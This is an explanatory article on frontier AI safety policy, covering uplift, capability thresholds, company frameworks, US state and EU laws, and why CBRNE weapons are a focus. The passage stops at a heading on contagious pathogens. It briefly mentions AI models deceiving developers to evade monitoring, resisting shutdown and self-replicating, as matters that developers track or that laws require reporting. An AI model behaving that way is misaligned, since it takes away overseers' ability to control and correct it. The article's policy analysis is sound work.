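# Frontier Model Safety: Weapons of Mass Harm, Civilization-Scale Risk and the Standard Deployed AI Must Meet

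## What frontier model safety means and where the category came from

Frontier model safety is the part of AI safety that aims to prevent very large harms arising from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Those harms, which models could cause or help people cause, include attacks with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on power or water systems, and a loss of human control over AI systems. Governments and AI companies have treated the subject as its own field since 2023 but have never agreed on one definition, so the one given here is a working definition. It excludes spam filters, which are neither advanced nor general, and leaks of customer databases, because the harm does not come from anything the model can do.

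### Basic terms

A *general-purpose model* can do many kinds of task, so its developer cannot list its uses in advance. The language model behind a chatbot can draft a letter to a landlord, translate a recipe and find the fault in a computer program. AlphaFold is not general-purpose, because it only predicts the shapes of proteins. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) gave the models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is, because newer models are far more capable.

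*CBRNE* stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and (high-yield) explosive weapons. A nerve agent is a chemical weapon, and a bomb that scatters radioactive material is a radiological one. Most company documents use the shorter CBRN, which leaves out explosives.

A *threat model* describes how a model's capability could lead to harm, specifying the actor, the steps and the outcome. For example, a small group without specialist training might use a model to do technical work it couldn't otherwise do, and so obtain a known chemical weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, traces the method to cybersecurity and national security in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask where a model would help cause it, or start from a capability and ask where it might lead. The Forum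 recommends doing both.

*Uplift* is how much better someone does at a task with the model than with the other tools available. If novices with a search engine complete two steps of a ten-step practice exercise and similar novices with a model complete five, the uplift is three steps. The result depends heavily on the comparison, and developers do not all use the same one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI as measuring against the tools available in 2021 and Google DeepMind as measuring against a world without generative AI.

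A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. In the policy that METR surveyed, Anthropic set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use CBRN weapons. A *safeguard* is any measure that keeps a dangerous capability from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run filters that block answers before they reach the user, limit who gets access, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

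### What separates it from other kinds of AI safety

Content moderators review individual posts, images or chatbot replies and remove those that break a rule, and a single mistake usually does limited damage. People who work on bias look for unequal treatment across many decisions, as when a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men. Product safety engineers mostly check whether a product works as its maker intended, such as whether a car's brakes hold in the rain. A frontier model can pass that last test and still be dangerous, because it can give an attacker correct, clear advice without malfunctioning.

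The Frontier Model Forum identifies these risks by four features: the model adds to the danger beyond what search engines and other existing tools already allow; the harm could be severe and widespread; a credible path leads to it, even if an unlikely one; and it could be sudden or irreversible. Aviation and nuclear power grew safer partly because engineers studied accidents and corrected their causes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that global or irreversible harms take away that feedback. Developers therefore have to judge events that have never happened, largely from expert opinion, whereas a nuclear engineer could consult records of component failure. Developers also face opponents who deliberately search for weaknesses, which is a smaller concern in aviation.

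In practice, companies do not always separate catastrophic risks from other harms. Those that signed the White House's voluntary commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promised to test their models for a single list of risks that included help with biological weapons as well as bias and discrimination. Cohere's framework, as METR summarises it, covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

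Disinformation is the hardest case to place. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation among the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops held by two Washington think tanks in the summer of 2023, grouped disinformation with job losses and algorithmic discrimination, as harms that do not mainly come from the most advanced systems. Much of the disagreement goes away if disinformation is judged by what a stronger model would add. Cheap, old systems can already produce falsehoods in bulk, but more capable models might well be better at tailoring persuasion to each reader. Toner and Fist also warned that policymakers who focused only on frontier models would neglect most of the harm that AI does.

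### Why generality matters

A vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same model the same question, such as how a virus enters a human cell, and the correct answer helps both. The developer cannot see who is asking or why. Anderljung and colleagues observe that whether a model's behavior is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that developers cannot see while they build it. Labeling a model "for medical research only" therefore does not remove the hazard, because the model's abilities stay the same. Removing the ability altogether would hinder drug discovery, which also relies on the biological knowledge that could lower barriers to a weapon.

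Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper's definition of frontier AI leaves out such narrow tools. Someone who builds a tool to maximise toxicity has shown their intent, and the law can hold them liable far more easily than it can the developer of a chatbot with many other uses.

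Generality also undermines the usual approach of writing rules for particular settings, such as hospitals, police forces and power stations. Those rules reach users whom a regulator can identify and inspect, but not criminals or hostile states. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that governments would have to place duties on the developer, from training through the period after release, and gave three reasons why this would be difficult.

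They called one of these the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills have sometimes appeared abruptly, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute whether these jumps are real or come from how people measure performance. The problem remains even if the jumps are not real, because models also gain abilities after release. Users found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers. Customers retrain models on their own data, or connect them to search engines and other software. A test on the day of release can miss these later gains, and no one can test for every task a general-purpose model might perform.

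The deployment safety problem is that determined users find ways around refusals and filters, so a safeguard that works one month may fail the next. The proliferation problem arises because training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 but running a finished one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. An open copy of AlphaFold 2 took longer to appear, about two years. The paper concedes that its examples are not necessarily typical and that some of this copying did good.

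### From a research paper to company frameworks

Developers were testing for these dangers before the category was clearly defined. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI summit, OpenAI reported that outside testers had examined GPT-4 before its release for the ability to help with CBRN weapons, cyber risk, risks from tool use and the ability to replicate itself.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, was the first full treatment of the category. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. They proposed safety standards, reporting duties that would let governments see what developers were building, and enforcement, possibly through licences. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. Toner and Fist considered licensing premature and wanted governments to start with reporting. They also warned that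 powerful incumbents might capture the rules, which is a reasonable worry given that company staff helped write the field's founding paper.

The White House announced its commitments with seven companies in the same month. The companies promised testing that would cover chemical, biological and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the control of physical systems through tools, and self-replication. The commitments did not name nuclear weapons or explosives. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies joined in September. In July, the promises about particular models had applied only to models stronger than any yet released. The September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), set the threshold at each company's own best model, so the promises could also cover new models from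 companies behind the leaders.

Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, according to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). Between the two, on 1 and 2 November, Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, deliberate or not, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They also called fairness, privacy and bias critically important, but addressed them in a separate paragraph. Britain launched the first government AI Safety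 Institute at the summit.

In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies went further. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates signed alongside the American companies.

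Each of these texts drew the frontier in a slightly different place.

| Text | Models that count | Narrow models |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Broadly trained, adaptable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety | Excluded |
| White House, July 2023 | Generative models more powerful overall than any yet released | Image generators included |
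| White House, September 2023 | Generative models more powerful overall than the company's current best | Not addressed |
| UK government, Bletchley, November 2023 | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day | Included where they could cause harm |
| UK government, Seoul, May 2024 | General-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced of the day | Excluded |

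Toner and Fist pointed out in 2023 that "frontier" can mean either the moving edge of what AI can do or any model above a fixed level of risk. The first definition drops a dangerous model once newer ones overtake it, even though it is no less dangerous than before, while the second covers a growing number of models, including some that nobody would call advanced. Toner and Fist favoured the moving edge as the more workable basis for regulation, and the summit texts followed that approach. Lawmakers have still not settled the matter. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the rules still differ on which models and companies they cover.

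By METR's count, twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Ten of them were among the sixteen original Seoul signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, are not on METR's list. California has since begun to require large developers to publish frameworks. But publication is weak evidence of quality. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers credited five of the largest developers with new or fuller frameworks and still judged that the documents "have weak teeth".

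In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have the dangerous capabilities in their definition. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. They take in images as well as text, operate other software, and carry out long technical tasks with little direction. They also help build their successors, and OpenAI wrote in 2026 that the prospect of AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". METR reported in 2025 that language models could give detailed advice relevant to creating a biological weapon, though such advice does not by itself show that a novice could succeed with it.

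## Which harms are severe enough to count

A company that writes a safety framework has to choose which harms to include, and it leaves most AI harms to other policies and laws. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described how its members choose. If a risk has all four features the Forum looks for, the developer sets capability thresholds for it and may have to halt release or further training when a model crosses one.

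### Four tests from the Forum, five from OpenAI

*Heightened marginal risk* means danger beyond what existing tools allow. A model might let low-skilled people build chemical weapons, which previously required a state's resources, or it might create a new kind of risk. *Severity and scale* means severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, although the Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard figure. *Credibility* means that someone can trace a path from the model to the harm. Because developers have little evidence about such paths, they have to allow for more capable future models without speculating. *Velocity and irreversibility* means that the harm happens at once or can't be undone, usually with too little warning for the developer to react.

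OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar list, based partly on Meta's framework. OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Apart from measurability, these criteria closely match the Forum's features but are more sharply defined. "Net new" means that the attacker could not have caused the harm, at that scale or for that cost, with tools like those of 2021. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework. The list was still in use two weeks later, in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model Astra had crossed the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

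Measurability has no counterpart on the Forum's list. It depends on the state of testing rather than the harm itself, so it can exclude a danger of any size. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to a list of research topics, even though a nuclear explosion is about as severe as a single event can be. The company argued that a working nuclear weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It still builds its models to refuse dangerous questions about these weapons.

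One example is a person with basic training in biology who uses a model to produce a known, contagious pathogen. OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes almost exactly this case. The harm is net new if the person could not have done this with the tools of 2021. It is severe because an outbreak could kill thousands. It is plausible and measurable because specialists can break the path into stages and test a model's knowledge at each one, including how well it solves laboratory problems. Both lists accept a harm that is either sudden or irreversible. An outbreak takes weeks to spread, but it qualifies as irreversible because nobody can call back a contagious pathogen.

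Suppose a criminal gang uses a chatbot to write thousands of convincing letters asking pensioners for money. The harm is credible and easy to measure, and the victims could lose a great deal in total. But the case fails on severity because each loss is small beside the figures in the frameworks, and it fails on velocity because the losses come one by one, so banks and police can spot the pattern, warn people and recover some of the money. Marginal risk is harder to judge. The gang could have written such letters more slowly without a model, but a model that held a million tailored conversations at once would give the gang a new capability.

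### Where the severity lines fall

A severity threshold needs a number to be applied consistently, and the published numbers differ greatly. California's SB 53, as enacted, sets the line at death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws). Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York adopted the same figure when it amended its RAISE Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also sets the line at more than 50 people.

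Companies and emergency planners use other figures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document it published to meet its legal duties, follows the California threshold. xAI's draft risk framework of February 2025 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic above 1,000 deaths. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković gave a widely used definition of a global catastrophe, under which 10 million deaths would clearly qualify and 10,000 would not. They left the range between open.

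| Text | People harmed | Multiple of the state line |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 1 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 1 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 1 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | 1 |
| xAI, draft of February 2025 | More than 100 dead | 2 |
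| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 dead | 20 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | At least 40 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million dead | 200,000 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because some count injuries and others only deaths. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed none would meet California's threshold, but OpenAI's summary of that threshold mentions only deaths.

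Most of these texts also set a financial threshold, which a risk can meet even if no one is hurt. California and New York set it at more than $1 billion in property damage, and California does not count a fall in share prices. xAI's draft also used $1 billion. The UK register uses tens of billions of pounds, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework hundreds of billions of dollars, and Bostrom and Ćirković $10 trillion.

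The states' figure of 50 is a convention. An earlier version of SB 53 set the line at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York also began at 100, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Both legislatures lowered the number to 50 while drafting or amending their bills, and neither number is based on anything specific to AI or weapons. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's definition, which the Forum quotes, gives no number. It refers to "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" that severely affect the population, the economy or the working of government.

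Ten million people is roughly the population of Portugal, but only about one in 800 people worldwide. Deaths on that scale could threaten the working of societies far from where the harm began, which fifty deaths would not do, however terrible for those affected. OpenAI's framework considers harm toward this upper end, estimating that a new biological agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths.

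A low severity threshold and a high one can both be sensible, because they trigger different consequences. Asking a company to write down its risks and report accidents is a fairly light demand, so a state can make it early. Crossing a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can delay or stop a product. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. People cause confusion when they use the phrase "catastrophic risk" without naming the document that defines it. OpenAI itself works with two definitions, and the monetary threshold in one is at least a hundred times higher than in the other.

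California's SB 53 also limits how the harm must come about. The model has to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A conventional bomb that killed 60 people would fall outside the weapons clause, which does not cover explosives. The cyberattack clause would not cover a hacker who blacked out a city by following a model's advice step by step, because a person was in charge throughout. The Forum and OpenAI both count such an attack as a danger, so California's definition is narrower than company practice on cyberattacks, even though its severity threshold is far lower.

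SB 53 has its own version of the marginal-risk test. It excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives it too. The law applies to a "foreseeable and material risk" but sets no minimum probability, so developers have to judge what that phrase means for an attack that has never happened.

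### What the laws require

SB 53 covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must publish a transparency report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

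Developers whose annual revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million must also publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must summarise their risk assessments in the report on each new model and send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use inside the company, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Most of the law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

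SB 53 does not forbid the release of any model. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could comply with a thin framework. But violating its own published framework breaks the law, so breaking promises that were voluntary in 2024 now carries a fine in California, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

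The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and most of it applies only after harm has occurred. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the clause on theft would not require a report. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

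New York's RAISE Act originally applied to companies that had spent $100 million on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Pozza and colleagues report that the amended act uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue but sets a stricter deadline, requiring developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that New York keeps the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger.

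New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, her office put the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

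Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the first such requirement in the United States. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its publication and reporting duties resemble those in the other two states. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

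The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties for large developers begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The committee version of California's SB 53 also included audits, delayed until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow, but the enacted law dropped them. Latham & Watkins describe the Illinois checks as compliance audits. These can usefully confirm that a company did what it promised, but a company with weak promises can still pass.

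Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that all three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes every major developer in the world. The firm counts a handful of models above 10²⁶ operations today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Computing power is easy to check in advance but is a rough guide to danger. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The law directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

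The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Duties for the developers of such models began on August 2, 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

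The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must write a framework, give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it must comply with the Act by other means. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework both as its published framework for California and as the public summary of its EU framework.

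### Which dangers make the list

The Forum found agreement forming around three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behavior. Only autonomous behavior lacks a long history. The Forum uses that term for systems that pursue goals in conflict with what people intend, or that speed up AI research so much that oversight falls behind. Every Forum member covers at least two of the three domains. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and keeps other autonomous abilities, such as self-replication and resisting shutdown, on its research list. California's three routes to catastrophe roughly match the Forum's domains.

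The EU Code lists four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 to address models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. The Forum's consensus list and SB 53 leave out harmful manipulation.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework but dropped it in April 2025. It argued that persuasion does not fit its criteria, which require harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations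 of misuse. It also supported bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-made content.

Fortune (2025) reported that specialists were divided over the revision as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories and greater attention to autonomous replication, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. The blogger Zvi gave the fullest criticism on persuasion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He quoted OpenAI's old Critical threshold, which described content so persuasive that it could move almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Zvi argued that no society could cope with such content, even with advance warning. He agreed that lesser forms of persuasion belonged outside the framework, but thought OpenAI should start measuring the extreme form long before any model was capable of it.

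Much of this dispute is about different levels of persuasive ability. An ordinary influence campaign fails several of the criteria, since people ran such campaigns before chatbots, the effects take time, and opponents can respond. Persuasion that worked on almost anyone would be net new and could be severe, for instance if it worked on the people who control weapons or dangerous plants. However, there is a lack of evidence that such an ability is possible. OpenAI keeps its research list for abilities that do not meet all the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. In 2025 it added nuclear weapons to that list, but not persuasion. Its stated reasons justify taking persuasion off the tracked list, but they do not explain why it is missing from the research list.

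OpenAI returned manipulation to its documents for legal reasons. Its Frontier Governance Framework, announced in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), covers all four of the EU Code's risks. The framework sets out three tiers of ability, with examples, for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The company thinks that monitoring use after release works better for manipulation than testing a model beforehand. That is plausible, because an influence campaign may consist of thousands of messages that look harmless individually, and only the pattern across accounts reveals it. But if a developer releases a model's weights, other people can run the model where the developer cannot monitor them.

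Politics probably also affects which harms count. The Forum observes that countries generally recognise the extreme risks and that international law already covers some of them, whereas culture shapes how people see other risks from AI. Governments can agree that a nerve agent attack is a catastrophe, but they are much less likely to agree on when campaigning becomes manipulation. A company that set a threshold for manipulation would have to take a side in that disagreement.

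### Harms that build up slowly

Manipulation belongs to a larger group of harms that the tests handle badly. Both lists favour harms that happen on a particular day and can be counted in casualties or dollars. If a model contributed to 40 separate accidents in a year, each killing 30 people, the total of 1,200 deaths would exceed the UK's threshold for a catastrophe. But California counts each incident separately, and none would reach 50 deaths. Other harms would happen too gradually to be tied to any incident, such as people losing trust in evidence, or handing so many decisions to software that they could no longer take them back.

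OpenAI's measurability criterion tilts the list further toward harms that can be tested for before release. A company can test a model's knowledge of virology at that stage, but not how ten years of use will affect a school system. Developers may guard only against the harms they know how to test for. Toner and Fist warned in 2023 that a focus on frontier models would miss most of the harm AI does, and that warning is quite relevant here.

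A slow harm can qualify in principle. Under both lists, irreversible harms can count as well as sudden ones, and OpenAI put AI self-improvement on its tracked list partly because the consequences might be impossible to repair. The Forum also describes a slow harm within its own domains, which it calls "risk creep". If each new model adds only a little danger beyond what is already available, every model can pass a test of marginal risk while the total danger keeps rising.

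The usual defence is that other rules suit slow harms better. When damage builds up over years, regulators can measure it and change course, and the people harmed can complain or sue. A job applicant who suffers discrimination has a claim in many countries, and a court can order the employer to change its methods. These remedies don't help after a release of nerve agent, so someone has to act beforehand. The main tool in a frontier framework is to hold a model back or restrict it, which is a clumsy way to address harms that depend on how millions of people use the model over a decade. The frameworks were also never meant to cover every harm. The Forum describes them as an extra layer on top of ordinary risk management, and OpenAI notes that its other safeguards deal with many harms below its severity line. If a framework covered every serious harm, the few that could kill thousands in a week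 would get less attention.

This defence is convincing for fraud and discrimination, where agencies already keep watch and people can recover at least part of what they lost. It is much weaker for a harm that is both slow and irreversible. Often no agency has the job of measuring such a harm, and by the time the figures are clear enough to act on, it may be too late.

The EU comes closest to covering such cases. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It does not require a minimum number of deaths or that the harm come from a single incident. The Code also calls for signatories to look for risks beyond the four it names, but coverage depends largely on how thoroughly they search. The only systemic risks OpenAI lists in its Frontier Governance Framework are the Code's four.

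## Why chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons are included

Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons allow a few attackers to hurt a great many people at once. Someone with a knife has to reach each victim, whereas a gas, a pathogen or a large bomb harms whoever is nearby. The number of casualties therefore depends much more on the weapon and the place than on the number of attackers. If a model gave real help to even one small group, the result could be catastrophic.

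Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes the danger as beginning with a person who intends harm and a model that works well. Few steps separate the model from the casualties, and they are easy to write down, so the danger fits the threat models that developers use. Chin adds that writers on the subject only sometimes group explosives with the other four types of weapon.

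Governments also agree that most of these weapons should be restricted. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and later conventions banned their development. No such treaty covers high explosives, which armies, mines and quarries use lawfully.

### The stage at which attackers get stuck

Public reports on these weapons usually divide an attack into four stages: planning, acquiring materials, production and delivery. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) uses much the same division for biology, advising developers to check whether a model can help someone develop ideas, acquire materials and equipment, design the weapon or release it. An attacker has to complete every stage, so whether the attack happens depends largely on the hardest one, which differs from weapon to weapon.

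The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting fissile material, which only large industrial plants can make. The states that own these plants guard what they produce. Before the September 2001 attacks, Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who showed him a sketch of a bomb. Bin Laden claimed to have fissile material but almost certainly had none, so the sketch was of no use to him, and a model's advice would not have helped him either.

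Obtaining the material is the main obstacle to radiological weapons too. States license and track strong radioactive sources, and the radiation endangers whoever handles them. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article on AI and terrorism, notes that no radiological or nuclear terrorist attack has yet occurred. A radiological weapon would probably kill few people directly. It would mainly cause contamination that forces people out of buildings and is expensive to remove, so an attack is more likely to cross the financial thresholds in laws and frameworks than the thresholds for deaths.

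Chemical attackers have mostly had trouble with production and delivery. Several groups have obtained or made poisonous chemicals, but they rarely had enough of high enough quality, or an effective way to spread them. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, said the victims were dying from the blasts, not the gas. The Islamic State grew out of that group and at one point controlled more people than live in New York City, yet the mustard gas it made between 2015 and 2017 was weak.

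Making a biological weapon requires practical skill above all. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily write down. An attacker also needs a laboratory and a dangerous organism to start from. Delivery is a further obstacle for pathogens that do not pass from person to person.

No single stage has stopped bombers so reliably. Bomb-making instructions were in print long before the internet, and the knowledge is common in armies and industry. Plots still fail often, and Breaking Defense names technical incompetence and poor logistics as major causes, both of which can occur at any stage.

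| Weapon | Stage that has mostly stopped small groups | Main obstacle | Difference that advice could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Acquiring materials | States make and guard fissile material | Very small |
| Radiological | Acquiring materials | Controls on radioactive sources, and danger to the handler | Small |
| Chemical | Production and delivery | Quality, quantity and dispersal | Moderate |
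| Biological | Production, and delivery if the agent is not contagious | Laboratory skill, then access to a laboratory and an organism | Large |
| Explosive | None in particular | Incompetence and poor planning | Moderate, from a much lower barrier |

These judgements apply to individuals and small groups. A state weapons programme already has laboratories, staff and money, so it would use a model differently. The higher of Anthropic's two CBRN thresholds in May 2025 covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for instance by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work.

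### Where advice changes the odds

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which studies how smaller wars could add to the danger from AI, offers a useful way to think about what advice can do. It splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt an attack, how often an attempt succeeds, and how severe a successful attack is. Its most confident conclusion is that the success rate would rise, and its conclusions about biological attacks are especially uncertain.

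Technical advice helps an attacker more when the main obstacle is the technical work than when it is getting the material. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attacker has a one in two chance of getting the material for one weapon and a one in 100 chance of getting the technical work right, so one attempt in 200 succeeds. An adviser who raises the second chance to one in ten raises the overall chance to one in 20. For another weapon, suppose the chance of getting the material is one in 10,000 and the chance of getting the technical work right is one in two. One attempt in 20,000 succeeds, and even perfect advice only raises that to one in 10,000. Over 100 attempts, the adviser adds four or five successful attacks with the first weapon and almost certainly none with the second.

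Knowledge and material are harder to separate in practice. Obtaining material also takes know-how, so the Forum wants developers to check whether their models help people acquire it. Even in biology, the Forum cautions, information alone may not be enough, because an attacker would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore treats its basic threshold, significant help to people with limited scientific expertise, mainly as a reason for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

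Advice can also increase the number of attempts. Very few people have ever had both the training to make a biological weapon and the wish to kill strangers at random, and a model could supply some of the training to a person who already has the wish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI assistants could give the required skills to orders of magnitude more people, and so increase the risk by orders of magnitude. An increase in risk of that size doesn't follow directly, because most of those people would never want to use the skills and the rest would still lack a laboratory.

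Plots might become harder to detect as well. The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026) argues that chemical and biological attacks are so complex that security services should become aware of the planning. Complex plots are easier to detect partly because they require recruiting experts, any of whom might talk. Someone who consults a model needs fewer accomplices, although the company that runs the model may notice the questions.

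### Why contagious pathogens could do the most damage

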